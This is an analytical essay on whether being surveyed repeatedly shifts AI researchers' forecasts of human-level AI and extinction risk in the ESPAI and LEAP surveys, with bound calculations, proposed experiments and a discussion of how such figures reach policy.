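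Harford suggests that forecasting makes people notice how little they understand. People who try to explain how a flush toilet works soon find that they can't, and similar experiments with policies such as the Affordable Care Act left participants humbler and more moderate. The paper abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018) also groups tournaments with such exercises. An AI researcher who has to justify a forecast of 0% or 90% in writing might choose a less extreme number for the same reason. That would narrow the spread of forecasts but could leave the median unchanged.

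Practice can also improve forecasting skill separately from knowledge of the subject. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training made geopolitical forecasts 6 to 11% more accurate than those of an untrained control group. The training didn't have to supply any facts about the countries involved. Accuracy was measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

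Seeing other people's forecasts had limited influence in a study by Chen (2023), *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments*. In the study, 518 members of the public made predictions on topics such as carbon dioxide levels, poverty and armed conflict, saw the forecasts and reasoning of five supposed teammates, and could then revise their own. Two of the nine average predictions changed significantly, and the predictions did not become more accurate. The study took place in a single session of at most 90 minutes, so it does not show what months of such exchanges would do.

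The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI risk among other subjects, ran for months. It was part of the Forecasting Research Institute project that also tested the "1 in X" format. Experts and superforecasters forecast catastrophes and tried to persuade one another, yet the AI experts' published median for extinction from AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'. The argument had not brought the groups together, though the gap doesn't show how far either had moved. The reason the superforecasters' estimates were so much lower was still under discussion in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an 80,000 Hours interview with one of the project's leaders. The Institute later arranged another exchange, between AI-risk sceptics and people concerned about the risk, and the two sides again ended far apart.

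Both projects combined repeated questions with opponents' arguments, so any change in forecasts might not show what the questions do alone. The lack of agreement between AI experts and superforecasters is more useful. Households that start with very different inflation forecasts tend to move closer together, probably in part because they can all find the same official figure. The experts and superforecasters had no such figure for extinction, which may help explain why they still disagreed.

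### What AI experts could learn between rounds

People who know a subject well change their answers less when a survey keeps asking about it. This is true of educated and retired Americans, and Kim and Binder also found it in a survey of company executives, whose inflation forecasts were only 0.2 to 0.3 points lower after two further quarterly rounds. This suggests a small effect among AI experts, but an expert in machine learning isn't necessarily an expert in when machines will do every job. More than half of the respondents to the 2023 ESPAI did not claim a view of their own on the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The Forecasting Collaborative, a large group of social scientists, predicted trends in their own areas of research no more accurately, on average, than simple statistical models did. So on long-range questions, Tomasz may be more like Ines than his publications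 suggest.

Repeated questioning can affect professional forecasters too. Gautier and Montornès cite a 2021 study of the American Survey of Professional Forecasters, which found that repeated participation reduced the uncertainty forecasters reported. These economists forecast growth and inflation for a living, so they probably had little left to learn about the official figures. The study suggests that experts' stated confidence can rise with practice even if they have learned nothing that justifies it.

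Forecasts about AI should then change more between survey rounds when there is something to look up. Benchmark forecasts should behave much like inflation forecasts, because a benchmark has a published score and a recent trend. An economist who has never heard of a particular benchmark may guess wildly in the first round, look up the trend and give a much better forecast in the second. Forecasts about a researcher's own specialty should hardly change, like forecasts of household income, because the researcher already follows the subject.

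Nobody publishes an official rate for extinction or a confirmed date for full automation, so the closest thing Tomasz can look up is other people's opinions, including the results of earlier surveys. If he types 1%, later reads that the median researcher said 5%, and types 3% the next time, he has learned what his colleagues think but perhaps nothing about AI. If many respondents did the same, their answers would cluster more closely around the published median, and the field would appear to be reaching a consensus. Reading earlier results could also make him less certain, as it should if he finds that well-informed people disagree by a factor of ten.

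The inflation studies give no reason to expect repeated questions to push AI-risk forecasts in a particular direction. Households lowered their inflation forecasts because they had started too high and the official figure was lower. AI researchers disagree about whether their forecasts of extinction risk start too high or too low, and no early outcome will correct them.

The time between rounds also matters. In the Michigan survey, with six months between interviews, the average effect was a quarter of the size of the first monthly step in New York. Researchers who answer ESPAI a second time do so after a year or more, so probably little of the first survey's effect on their forecasts remains. Monthly panellists have much less time to forget, and they are also more tempted to take shortcuts, such as repeating last month's answer to a question about 2100 when they have no new fact to look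 up.

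## Telling the effect of asking from real change in AI forecasts

In the summer of 2022, ESPAI respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. In October 2023, respondents gave it the same chance of arriving by 2047. Developments in AI between the surveys, including the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, could explain the change, but some 2023 respondents had also answered in 2022. Households lower their inflation forecasts after taking a survey a few times, so having been asked before may also have led some researchers to forecast an earlier date for HLMI.

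Without an experiment on AI researchers, the best available evidence comes from calculations using published results. These can show how large the effect of asking would have to be to explain a change in forecasts, but not how large it was.

### Three sources of change

The change in a published forecast from one round to the next is a sum:

change = real change of opinion + change in who answers + effect of earlier asking

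Suppose, using invented figures, that the average date given in round one is 2060. By round two, news alone would have moved the same people's average to 2055. But a slightly different group answers round two, and their average would have been 2053 if none of them had been surveyed before. Some of them took part in round one, which leads them to give earlier dates, so the published average is 2052. Of the eight-year shift, five years are real change, two come from the change in who answers and one comes from earlier asking. In a real survey, the published results would show only the eight-year total.

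Chance adds some noise to the total. Grace and colleagues tested the fall from 2022 to 2023 among respondents who answered in years, comparing averages after discarding the most extreme answers. The difference was very unlikely to be due to sampling error (p = 0.0001). Smaller shifts are less reliable. AI Impacts first published the 2022 date as 2059, but according to Grace and colleagues, small changes to the code and data cleaning later made it 2060. That one-year correction is as large as the whole change since 2016.

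Real change in this calculation includes the influence of the published results, because they can also affect researchers who never took the survey. Comparing repeat participants with newcomers would not detect this influence.

### How far repeat participants would have had to move

Taking an earlier survey can only change the answers of people who took it, so its effect on the published date is the share of repeat participants multiplied by the average change it causes in their answers. AI Impacts hasn't published that share, but the number of people who answered the previous edition sets an upper limit on it. The last column of the table shows how much each repeat participant's forecast would have had to change for this effect alone to explain the whole change in the published date.

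| Edition | 50% chance of HLMI | Change | Largest possible share of repeat participants | Change needed in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | | | |
| 2022 | 2060 | 1 year earlier | 48% (352 of 738) | 2 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 13 years earlier | 27% (738 of 2,778) | 49 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 5 years earlier | 100% | 5 years |

Changed answers from the 2022 respondents could not have caused the whole 13-year fall in the average HLMI forecast. Even if all 738 had returned, they would have had to move their average forecast 49 years earlier, from 2060 to 2011. If they had all said that HLMI already existed, the overall average would have fallen by only about ten years.

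The true share of repeat participants was surely much lower than 27%, because a repeat participant had to publish at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and at one of the six venues in 2022, and answer both surveys. If half of the 738 published again and 40% of those answered, they made up about 5% of the 2023 respondents. If having taken the survey before made each of them name a date five years earlier, the published date would have moved by about three months.

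The bound assumes that the published date is an average of respondents' dates, but the organisers took it from an average of respondents' probability curves. In 2022 the average curve reached 10% in 2029 and 50% in 2060, so if it rose evenly in between, it was at about 33% in 2047. If everyone else stayed at 33%, the repeat participants would have had to give HLMI a 96% chance by 2047, on average, to bring the combined curve to 50%. If the 2022 curve had already reached 37% by 2047, they would have needed to average 86%. Under the method the organisers used, the explanation is therefore extremely implausible but not impossible.

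Other surveys besides ESPAI also ask researchers about HLMI. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 authors from the same two conferences, according to Grace and colleagues. If those 524, the 352 respondents from 2016 and the 738 from 2022 had all been different people, and all had answered in 2023, repeat participants would have made up 58% of the sample, and each would have had to move their forecast by 22 years. Hardly any of those conditions can have held.

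The bound also makes a more serious simplification by assuming that the survey didn't influence people who didn't answer it. A researcher might open the questionnaire, read a few questions and close it, as up to 492 people did in 2023, or hear about it from a colleague. They would then count as a newcomer in the next round, despite having already been exposed to the survey. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers in 2022. If merely receiving the survey changed their views, the affected share of the 2023 sample could have been well above 27%.

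### Authors from the new venues

A comparison that Grace and colleagues made for another purpose largely deals with this problem. To see whether the four venues added in 2023 had changed the forecasts, they compared participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML (58%) with the rest. The two groups' dates for HLMI were three months apart, and for 33 of the 38 milestones compared, the gap was less than half a year.

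Adding the venues therefore made almost no difference to the forecast HLMI date. The two groups' forecasts for full automation of labour were about six years apart, so adding the venues could account for two or three of the 48 years by which that forecast fell.

The comparison is also evidence about the effect of asking, because most repeat participants must be among the NeurIPS and ICML authors. If earlier asking had caused the entire 13-year fall, authors from the new venues, most of whom had never received the survey, would still have said about 2060. The NeurIPS and ICML authors would then have had to give dates about 22 years earlier than that to bring the combined figure down to 2047. The actual gap between the two groups was three months.

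This is better evidence than the bound because it doesn't depend on how many people answered twice. It would also reveal most of any effect on people who received the 2022 survey and ignored it. But some researchers from the new venues had published at NeurIPS or ICML a year earlier and may have taken the 2022 survey. The groups might also differ in some way that cancels out an effect of asking. Grace and colleagues give no margin of error for the three months, so asking could have moved the date by a year or so. It can't have been the main cause of the fall, though.

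### Changes in who answers

The mix of respondents can also change by region, which affects the forecasts more than venue does. People who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and they made up about 39% of the 2023 respondents in the regional comparison. If their share had grown by ten percentage points since 2022, the published date would have moved about one year earlier. Even if their share had grown from zero to 100%, the date would have moved by only 11 years.

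Asian graduates were also less likely to respond, at 84% of the average rate. Giving them their full weight would make the date forecast in the 2023 survey a bit less than a year earlier. Such non-response bias makes every edition slightly wrong, but it distorts the trend only if the bias changes between editions.

It is harder to check whether people with certain opinions avoid the survey. AI Impacts reports a tiny informal poll suggesting that opinions might explain about 10% of refusals. Grace thinks this is too high, and that even 10% would have a small effect. The effect on the headline figure does seem small. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If one in ten non-respondents would have given a lower chance, and the rest resembled those who took part, the share in the whole invited population would be 53% and the median would still be 5%.

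Grace also suggests measuring this bias by paying some people much more than $50. Suppose AI Impacts offered $300 to a random tenth of invitees, and 30% of them answered instead of 15%. If 46% of respondents offered $50 gave extinction at least a 10% chance, but only 42% of those offered $300 did, then about 38% of the additional, more reluctant respondents must have done so. (All the results are invented.) If the two groups gave the same answers, reluctance to take the survey would have little to do with opinion, at least among people whom money can persuade.

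### Why the bound fails for 2024

The 2024 edition had 1,580 respondents, fewer than the 2,778 of the year before, so all of them could have been repeat participants. In that case, being surveyed could explain the forecast's fall from 2047 to 2042 if it moved each person's forecast five years earlier. If, as guessed before, half published again and 40% of those answered, repeat participants would make up about a third of the sample. Their forecasts would each have had to move by 14 years, which is hard to believe of a 16-minute survey taken 14 months earlier. Unlike the conclusion for 2023, however, this one relies on guesses about the share of repeat participants.

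The mix of respondents may also have changed. The response rate fell from 15% to 10%. Portfolio reports that the organisers also believe researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. If these researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, the 2024 forecast is too late, and opinion in the field has moved by more than five years.

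The answers about extinction changed by amounts that asking or non-response could more easily produce. They hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, when the median for the general question stayed at 5% and the mean went from 15.7% to 16.2%. In 2024 the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

A small shift in answers from 5% or less to 10% or more was enough to double the median, as it was with the different wordings of the question. Across the three versions of the question combined, about 46.5% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance in 2023 and 51% did in 2024. This rise of four or five points is larger than sampling error would normally produce. If a third of the 2024 respondents had taken the 2023 survey, and taking it had led 13 in every 100 of them to raise their answer to 10% or more, that would explain the whole rise.

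A modest boycott would also produce the rise in concern about extinction. Suppose opinion in the field stayed the same, but one in ten of the 2024 non-respondents were sceptics who refused because of the survey's subject and would have taken part the year before. Their absence would raise the share giving at least a 10% chance from 46.5% to 51%, which matches the actual result. No particular evidence suggests that such a boycott began in 2024, and real change seems the more natural explanation after another year of rapid progress. Still, the rise in concern is weaker evidence of real change than the earlier fall in the HLMI date.

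AI Impacts could resolve much of this by recalculating each edition's forecasts without repeat participants. If the forecast among newcomers also moved from 2047 to 2042, earlier asking didn't cause the fall. The organisers could identify repeat participants in 2022, since they gave them their old questions again, so they may well be able to do so for the later editions too.

### When everyone has answered before

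This solution isn't available for LEAP, where everyone is a repeat participant from the second round on. If the panel's median date for some milestone moves by five years between 2025 and 2026, being asked could have moved each panellist by five years and so account for the whole change. The bound therefore rules nothing out. The Forecasting Research Institute called its report on the spring 2026 round *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Any such update combines the effects of the year's news with those of months of regular forecasting.

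That round offers a partial way to isolate the effect of the news. When it opened, the best AI system on METR's benchmark could complete software tasks that take a skilled human 1.5 hours, with 80% reliability. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. METR then added the new model on 8 May. Panellists who answered on 1 May and 10 May could have completed the same number of earlier rounds, so a difference between early and late answers need not come from practice. It could come from the new model, or from differences between the people who respond early and those who respond late. The Institute could check for such differences by comparing the same two groups in a month without such news.

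Isolating the effect of asking requires a fresh sample, and the comparison should cover several kinds of question. All three groups nearly agreed on the forecast for the end of 2026, which had a published starting figure and only eight months to run. Superforecasters forecast 3.5 hours and the public 3. The groups agreed much less on when a model will manage eight-hour tasks, with medians of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Months of practice might affect answers to one of these questions and not the other.

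A fresh sample for LEAP should consist of people who sign up for the whole panel but start later. A one-off survey of other experts is a poor substitute, because someone who agrees to answer one questionnaire may differ from someone who commits to years of monthly forecasting. If the one-off survey also draws on other professions or takes place in a different month, any of these differences could explain a gap between its results and LEAP's. The central banks' panels avoid the problem by admitting new people every month.

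Even a well-chosen fresh sample needs to be fairly large. If the Institute compared 100 newcomers with the original 339 experts on a simple measure, such as the share who expect some milestone before 2040, it could reliably detect a difference as small as about 16 percentage points. With 339 newcomers, it could detect a difference as small as 11 points.

### Separating the leavers from the learners

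By the second year, a panel differs from a fresh sample because its members have practice answering the survey and also because some of the original panellists have dropped out. In 2011, Das, Toepoel and van Soest, the team behind the Dutch panel studies, published a method for separating the effect of dropping out (attrition) from the effect of having been surveyed before (conditioning). It starts with no assumptions about the people who left.

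Suppose that 90% of the original panel is still taking part, and that 50% of these people expect the milestone before 2040. In a fresh sample, 40% do. The fresh sample represents what the complete original panel would say now if nobody had ever surveyed it. The unknown part is what the 10% who left would say. If all of them expected the milestone before 2040, the remaining panellists would have been at 33% without practice. If none of them did, the remaining panellists would have been at 44%. Practice has therefore raised the share among those who stayed by somewhere between 6 and 17 percentage points. (All the figures are invented.)

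The range is informative because it excludes zero. If only 70% of the panel remained and the answers were the same, the range would run from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 36, and we could not tell whether practice had any effect. Keeping people in the panel therefore matters as much as recruiting newcomers.

An assumption about the people who left can turn the range into a single estimate. The Institute has everyone's first-round answers, including those of people who later quit. If the panellists who stayed were at 42% in the first round and the complete panel was at 40%, one might assume that this two-point gap would have persisted. Without practice, the panellists who stayed would then be at 42% now, and practice would account for the remaining eight points. This estimate would be wrong if people left because of something that happened after the first round, such as a sceptic quitting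 because the monthly questions had begun to annoy him.

### An accidental experiment and a deliberate one

AI Impacts may already have the records for a rough test of the effect of asking. The organisers sent the 2022 ESPAI to a random half of the eligible authors and assigned the other half to another group's survey. Many authors from both halves must have published again and received the 2023 ESPAI, so the organisers could compare the 2023 answers of the two halves.

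The test would be weak. Suppose about 320 people from each half answered in 2023, and a third of those in the ESPAI half had also answered in 2022. The comparison could reliably detect an effect only if being asked in 2022 changed the answers of at least about one in three of these repeat participants. If the other group's survey also covered the future of AI, the comparison would measure the difference between the two surveys' effects rather than the effect of being asked.

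A deliberate experiment would work better if it randomised people after they had agreed to take part. Everyone would receive the same vague invitation and $50, and spend about 16 minutes on a questionnaire. A random half would answer ESPAI's questions about HLMI and extinction, and the other half would answer questions on an unrelated topic, such as peer review or computing budgets. Six months later, everyone would answer the same few questions about AI risk, ideally from a different research team so that they would feel no pressure to be consistent with their earlier answers.

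In this design, both groups have been surveyed and paid, so any difference must come from the subject of the questions. Dietterich was worried about this effect when he refused to answer the 2023 survey. The design would not measure the effect of receiving an invitation, and its results would apply only to researchers who agree to take surveys.

### Testing the questions and the arguments separately

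The psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a design in 1949 that can separate the effect of answering ESPAI's questions from the effect of reading the short arguments shown to some respondents. Respondents are randomly assigned to four groups. One group gets both the first questionnaire and the argument, one gets only the questionnaire, one gets only the argument, and one gets neither. All four then answer the same final questionnaire. The table gives invented averages for their final answers on the probability of extinction.

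| | Read no argument | Read the argument |
|---|---|---|
| No first questionnaire | 8% | 10% |
| First questionnaire | 9% | 14% |

Here the questionnaire alone adds one percentage point and the argument alone adds two. Together they add six, so the argument is more persuasive when people have first given their own estimate. Researchers could easily miss this without all four groups. In Field's study, for example, every participant rated the statements before reading a passage, so nobody can tell whether the passages would have had the same effect on people who had not rated the statements first.

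This design makes the estimates less precise. Answers to the extinction question vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points in 2023. If 2,780 researchers were divided among the four groups, the standard error would be 1.2 points for the effect of the questionnaire alone and 1.7 points for the extra effect of combining it with the argument. The survey couldn't reliably detect the invented effects, which are one point for the questionnaire alone and three for the combination's extra effect. The average effect of the questionnaire across people who did and didn't read the argument would be easier to detect, at 2.5 points with a standard error of 0.9.

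### How many researchers it would take

For behaviour, the stage at which the experimenter randomises matters a lot. Suppose that 2% of researchers would sign up for a workshop on AI safety within six months without being surveyed, and that taking the survey raises this to 4%.

An experiment could take 20,000 authors, about as many as ESPAI contacts, and invite a random half to the survey. If only 15% of those invited respond, the two-point effect on respondents raises the rate in the whole invited group by 0.3 points, from 2.0% to 2.3%. The standard error of the difference between the two halves is 0.2 points, so the experiment would have about a 30% chance of detecting the effect, even though the survey had doubled the rate among respondents.

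The experimenter could instead invite everyone and randomise those who agree to take part. At the same response rate, roughly 18,500 working addresses yield about 2,780 participants, half of whom get the questions about AI risk. The comparison is then between 4% and 2%, and the difference of two percentage points has a standard error of 0.65. The chance of detecting it is close to 90%. Randomising invitations would require about 90,000 authors to do as well, several times as many as publish at the six venues in a year.

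These figures assume that the experimenter counts sign-ups directly. If the experimenter instead used a follow-up questionnaire and half of the participants ignored it, the standard error would rise from 0.65 to about 0.9. The missing answers could also bias the result if the questions about extinction had made sceptics less likely to respond again.

A doubling is a generous assumption, since it is larger than the average effect in any of the pooled reviews of the question-behaviour effect. An increase from 2% to 2.5% would be closer to what those reviews found, and the experiment would need about 13,800 consenting researchers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

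## How the effect could reach policy

Being surveyed could affect policy by changing the forecasts that officials read, and even a change too small for any affordable experiment to detect could matter. It could lead some respondents to advise governments or sign open letters. The published results could also influence later respondents who read them before answering. There is much stronger evidence that survey figures appear in documents for policymakers than that any of these effects occur.

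### In documents written for officials

RAND, an American research organisation, wrote *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mainly for US officials. The report cites ESPAI's 2047 date for HLMI and some of LEAP's first results, and warns that the form of the question greatly affects the answers. The citation doesn't show whether any official acted on the date.

The RAND report defines HLMI inconsistently. The summary correctly describes it as machines that outperform people at every task. But the chapter on forecasting methods uses a definition from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which covers machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. An official who read only that chapter would think researchers expected a far less capable kind of AI by 2047 than they actually did. RAND says that language models drafted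 most of the text and that the drafts sometimes conflated distinct concepts, which may explain the mistake.

The figures were also old. When RAND wrote in early 2026, the latest large survey it could cite was from October 2023. AI Impacts had collected newer answers in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026, when, as Portfolio notes, they were more than 18 months old. The HLMI date moved five years between the two surveys, so the delay probably misled readers more than any plausible effect of being surveyed did.

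There is a little evidence that people's policy recommendations depend on when they expect human-level AI. In policy exercises RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined human-level AI and how much time they thought they had. But RAND says that decision-makers have generally underused forecasts, partly because they can't tell from a bare probability what their own choices would change.

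A figure can change its meaning even earlier, in the organisers' own summary, as happened with a LEAP result. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the Institute asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. The Institute then reported the average answers as probabilities, such as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The two can differ a lot. A panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of his colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 20% for "rapid" even though he gives rapid progress no chance.

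### How four people in a hundred can double the median

Between 2023 and 2024, the median answer to ESPAI's general question about extinction or similar disempowerment doubled, but other summaries of researchers' answers rose much less. The 2024 figures below come from Portfolio.

| | 2023 | 2024 | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, general question | 5% | 10% | 100% |
| Mean, general question | 16.2% | 18.3% | 13% |
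| Share giving at least 10%, three wordings combined | 46.5% | 51% | 10% |

The median can jump like this because people answer in round numbers. Suppose 47 of 100 researchers answer 10% or more, as 47% did on the general question in 2023. The other 53 answer 5% or less. If four of them switch from 5% to 10%, 51 people answer 10% or more, and the median rises from 5% to 10%. The mean rises by only 0.2 percentage points.

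The actual mean rose by 2.1 points, about ten times as much. A few people moving from 5% to 10% can't fully explain that, so either others gave much higher answers than before or different people took part. The rise may also be partly due to chance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 1,321 people, about half of the sample, answered the general question in 2023. If half of the 2024 sample also got it, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in twenty.

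The arithmetic doesn't show why anyone changed their answer, and the median could fall back just as easily. If 51% of the people who got the general question answered at least 10%, two in a hundred returning to 5% would halve the median, and the drop would probably be reported as a sign that researchers had stopped worrying.

Because so many answers are round numbers, "at least 10%" and "more than 10%" can describe very different groups. The popular science site IFLScience quoted a passage from the 2023 study in which between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a "greater than 10 percent" chance, while the abstract of Grace and colleagues uses "at least". In 2024, 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The share above 10% was therefore between 26% and 51%, and well below half if many people answered exactly 10%. IFLScience also called the 5% median a mean, but the mean was more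 than three times as high.

### Reading the last survey before answering the next

According to the AI Impacts FAQ, ESPAI's 2022 invitation linked to the Google Scholar page for the 2016 survey, and its 2023 invitation linked to the 2016 abstract and a wiki page about the 2022 survey. An older version of that wiki page, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), went online the day the 2022 fieldwork ended, 14 months before the 2023 survey opened.

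Grace argues that these links hardly reveal that the survey covers extinction, since the 2016 abstract is entirely about when AI will reach various milestones and the wiki page mentions extinction only further down. That is a good reply to the concern that sceptics will notice the topic and decline to take part. But the abstract's focus on dates makes the links more of a problem for the survey's date questions, because an invitee who clicks may read other researchers' dates minutes before giving their own.

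People who are unsure of a number tend to give one close to a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Suppose five researchers would privately put the chance of extinction at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 50%. They read that the median in the last survey was 5%, and each moves halfway towards it. They now answer 3%, 3.5%, 5%, 12.5% and 27.5%. The median is still 5%, but the mean has dropped from 15.6% to 10.3% and the gap between the highest and lowest answers has halved. The field appears to be converging, but if the person at 50% had a good reason for that number, their new answer reflects that reason less.

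More generally, if a researcher's private view is x, the published figure is M and he gives it a weight of w, his answer is

answer = (1 − w)x + wM

Anchoring on an earlier survey's result narrows the spread between people's forecasts and slows the published trend. If researchers' real average moved from 2060 to 2047 and everyone gave the old figure a weight of 0.3, the new survey would report about 2051, and the spread would shrink by 30%. So anchoring would tend to hide real change rather than create it.

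ESPAI shows little sign of strong anchoring to earlier results. The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier soon after AI Impacts had published the previous forecast. The margin of error was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues attribute this to the larger sample, not to predictions converging. The median estimate of extinction risk stayed at 5% for one more edition and then rose. Old results could still have had a moderate influence on forecasts if the news had a stronger one.

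People may not remember the median, either. The 2023 paper's abstract reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, but it omits the 5% median for extinction. Someone who read only the abstract before the 2024 survey might well have remembered 10%. Nobody has tested whether this happened.

It will be even harder to test in the next edition, because the news now uses 10% to mean several different things. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) took its figure from Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* attributed a 10% chance of AI killing everyone to the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and also reported that more than 270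 experts saw a 10% chance of AI causing catastrophic harm within five years.

The last figure apparently comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 experts rated 24 risks. They judged 18 of these more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes in a business-as-usual scenario. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. A researcher who has seen all three headlines may remember only that experts gave a figure of 10%.

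That study used the Delphi method, in which the same experts answer questions over several rounds, usually seeing a summary of the group's answers in between. Comparing the first and last of its three rounds would show how far the experts converged but not why, since people may move towards a group because it has persuaded them or because they don't want to disagree with it.

LEAP panellists can also see earlier results, because the Forecasting Research Institute published the medians of all three groups from the spring 2026 round. An expert can learn, for example, that superforecasters expect a milestone two years sooner than his own group does. It may be sensible for him to then move his date a year earlier, because superforecasters have good records, but readers shouldn't count his new forecast and theirs as two independent opinions. When the Institute asks panellists to predict what other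 panellists will say, the published results are the best evidence available, and a conscientious panellist ought to use them.

An experiment could measure anchoring in ESPAI fairly easily. In the next edition, AI Impacts could show a random third of respondents the 5% median from the general wording in 2023, show another third the 10% median from the wording about losing control of AI, and show the rest neither. Everyone would then answer the same question. Both figures are real, so the experiment would not require deception. With as many respondents as in 2023, it could reliably detect a difference of six or seven percentage points in the share answering at least 10%. A weaker version would leave the links out of half the invitations, though most people probably never click them.

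Asking respondents whether they have read earlier results wouldn't be enough. People who follow such surveys are probably already more interested in AI risk, and their answers might differ for that reason.

### Respondents who go on to sign or advise

No known evidence links taking ESPAI or LEAP to any researcher's government advice, open letter or change of research topic. The closest evidence is Gates's follow-up, in which 12 of 82 researchers reported taking some new action at work after a long interview. Dietterich and van Erven are the clearest cases of researchers speaking publicly about ESPAI because they were contacted for it, and both criticised it.

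If ESPAI's respondents signed more letters than other researchers, this wouldn't show that the survey had influenced them, because people who work on AI safety would have signed letters anyway and may be more likely to respond. Grace says in the AI Impacts FAQ that they are often enthusiastic about the survey, and that a handful wrote in to check that their colleagues had been invited.

Invitations to the 2022 survey were random, which allows a fairer comparison. Grace and colleagues mention two widely signed letters on AI safety that appeared in 2023, before their next survey. Signing takes a minute, so the letters gave the 2022 respondents an easy way to act, which respondents to most surveys don't get. An investigator could count the signatures from each half of the author list.

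But so few of the invited authors took part that the test could reliably detect only a very large effect. Even if taking the survey had doubled the share who signed from 3% to 6%, the test would still have missed the difference about 70% of the time.

The researchers who got the most attention in September 2026 had much stronger reasons to speak out than having filled out a questionnaire. The L.A. Times reported that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about the risks, and that Hubinger, whose job is to align AI systems with human values, had supported him. People who work on these systems every day have reason to think about extinction without a 16-minute survey prompting them.

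Still, an effect on a handful of people could matter if one of them later wrote a minister's briefing. Nobody could trace the briefing back to the survey, because the researcher might not remember where their interest began. We therefore can't rule out that surveys influence policy this way, but that is a poor reason to believe they do.

### Rough guesses and policy decisions

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace gives two reasons for listening to researchers' guesses even if they are unreliable. First, the answers show that some people who work in AI worry about it destroying humanity, contrary to a common claim that would be very reassuring if it were true. Second, policy depends on guesses about the future anyway. A government deciding whether to speed up or regulate a technology implicitly guesses how large the benefits and harms will be. Grace thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed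 people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

She writes that researchers' predictions differ so widely that most must be quite inaccurate, so she doesn't ask governments to act on the exact numbers. She would often prefer urgent, more careful analysis of the problems the predictions point to. She also warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead, because respondents may have had permanent disempowerment in mind instead.

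RAND's review puts more weight on the weaknesses. The people who answer may be unusually optimistic about AI's potential, a change of wording can move the predicted date by decades, and no researcher has a record of predicting human-level AI correctly. The review also cites an analysis of 95 older predictions, in which forecasters tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they made the prediction. ESPAI doesn't fit that pattern very well. Its respondents put HLMI 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. Only the last two forecasts fall within the usual range, and the time remaining has shrunk faster than the years have passed.

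Both positions reject planning around a single number, and they differ mainly on how much a large collection of weak guesses is worth. The strongest argument for Grace's view is that averaging many guesses removes errors that point in different directions. It doesn't remove an error that everyone shares. With 1,321 answers, random error in the 2023 mean was only about 0.6 percentage points. If the questionnaire raised everyone's answer by two points, inviting ten times as many people would make the average more precise but wouldn't remove the two-point error. Grace could fairly reply that officials' own guesses have shared errors too, and that nobody publishes the wording that produced those guesses.

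RAND recommends using forecasts to choose scenarios worth preparing for, as defence planners do with a conflict over Taiwan. These planners prepare for such a conflict because it is plausible and would be very serious, without first agreeing on how likely it is.

### What would survive a modest effect

Suppose a "modest" effect means that being surveyed, now or in an earlier round, moves up to 5% of respondents across a threshold and shifts the average HLMI date by a year or two. This is a guess, and probably too high. The effect doesn't undermine a use of the figures if the conclusion would be the same without it.

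The claim that no AI researcher is worried is false whether or not being surveyed changes researchers' forecasts. About half of the 2024 respondents gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 10% chance, and taking away five points would still leave a very large group. About 126 researchers in the London survey also brought up existential risk in answer to an open question, which didn't ask for a probability.

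A survey effect is also unlikely to account for the majority in favor of more safety research. Portfolio reports that 72% of the 2024 respondents wanted more or much more of it. To create that majority, taking the survey would have to have changed the answers of at least 22 in every 100 respondents. A funder can safely conclude that most respondents would welcome more money for safety research, although non-response bias remains a separate problem.

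The conclusion that researchers now expect HLMI sooner than they did in 2022 also holds, because there were too few repeat respondents to explain why the forecast moved 13 years earlier. RAND considers the general move towards earlier dates a robust signal, partly because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. This agreement is weaker evidence if the methods influence one another. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction platform, can read ESPAI, and researchers can see the Metaculus forecast for human-level AI, which moved from about 2070 to about 2033 in six years. RAND acknowledges that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and may make the same mistakes.

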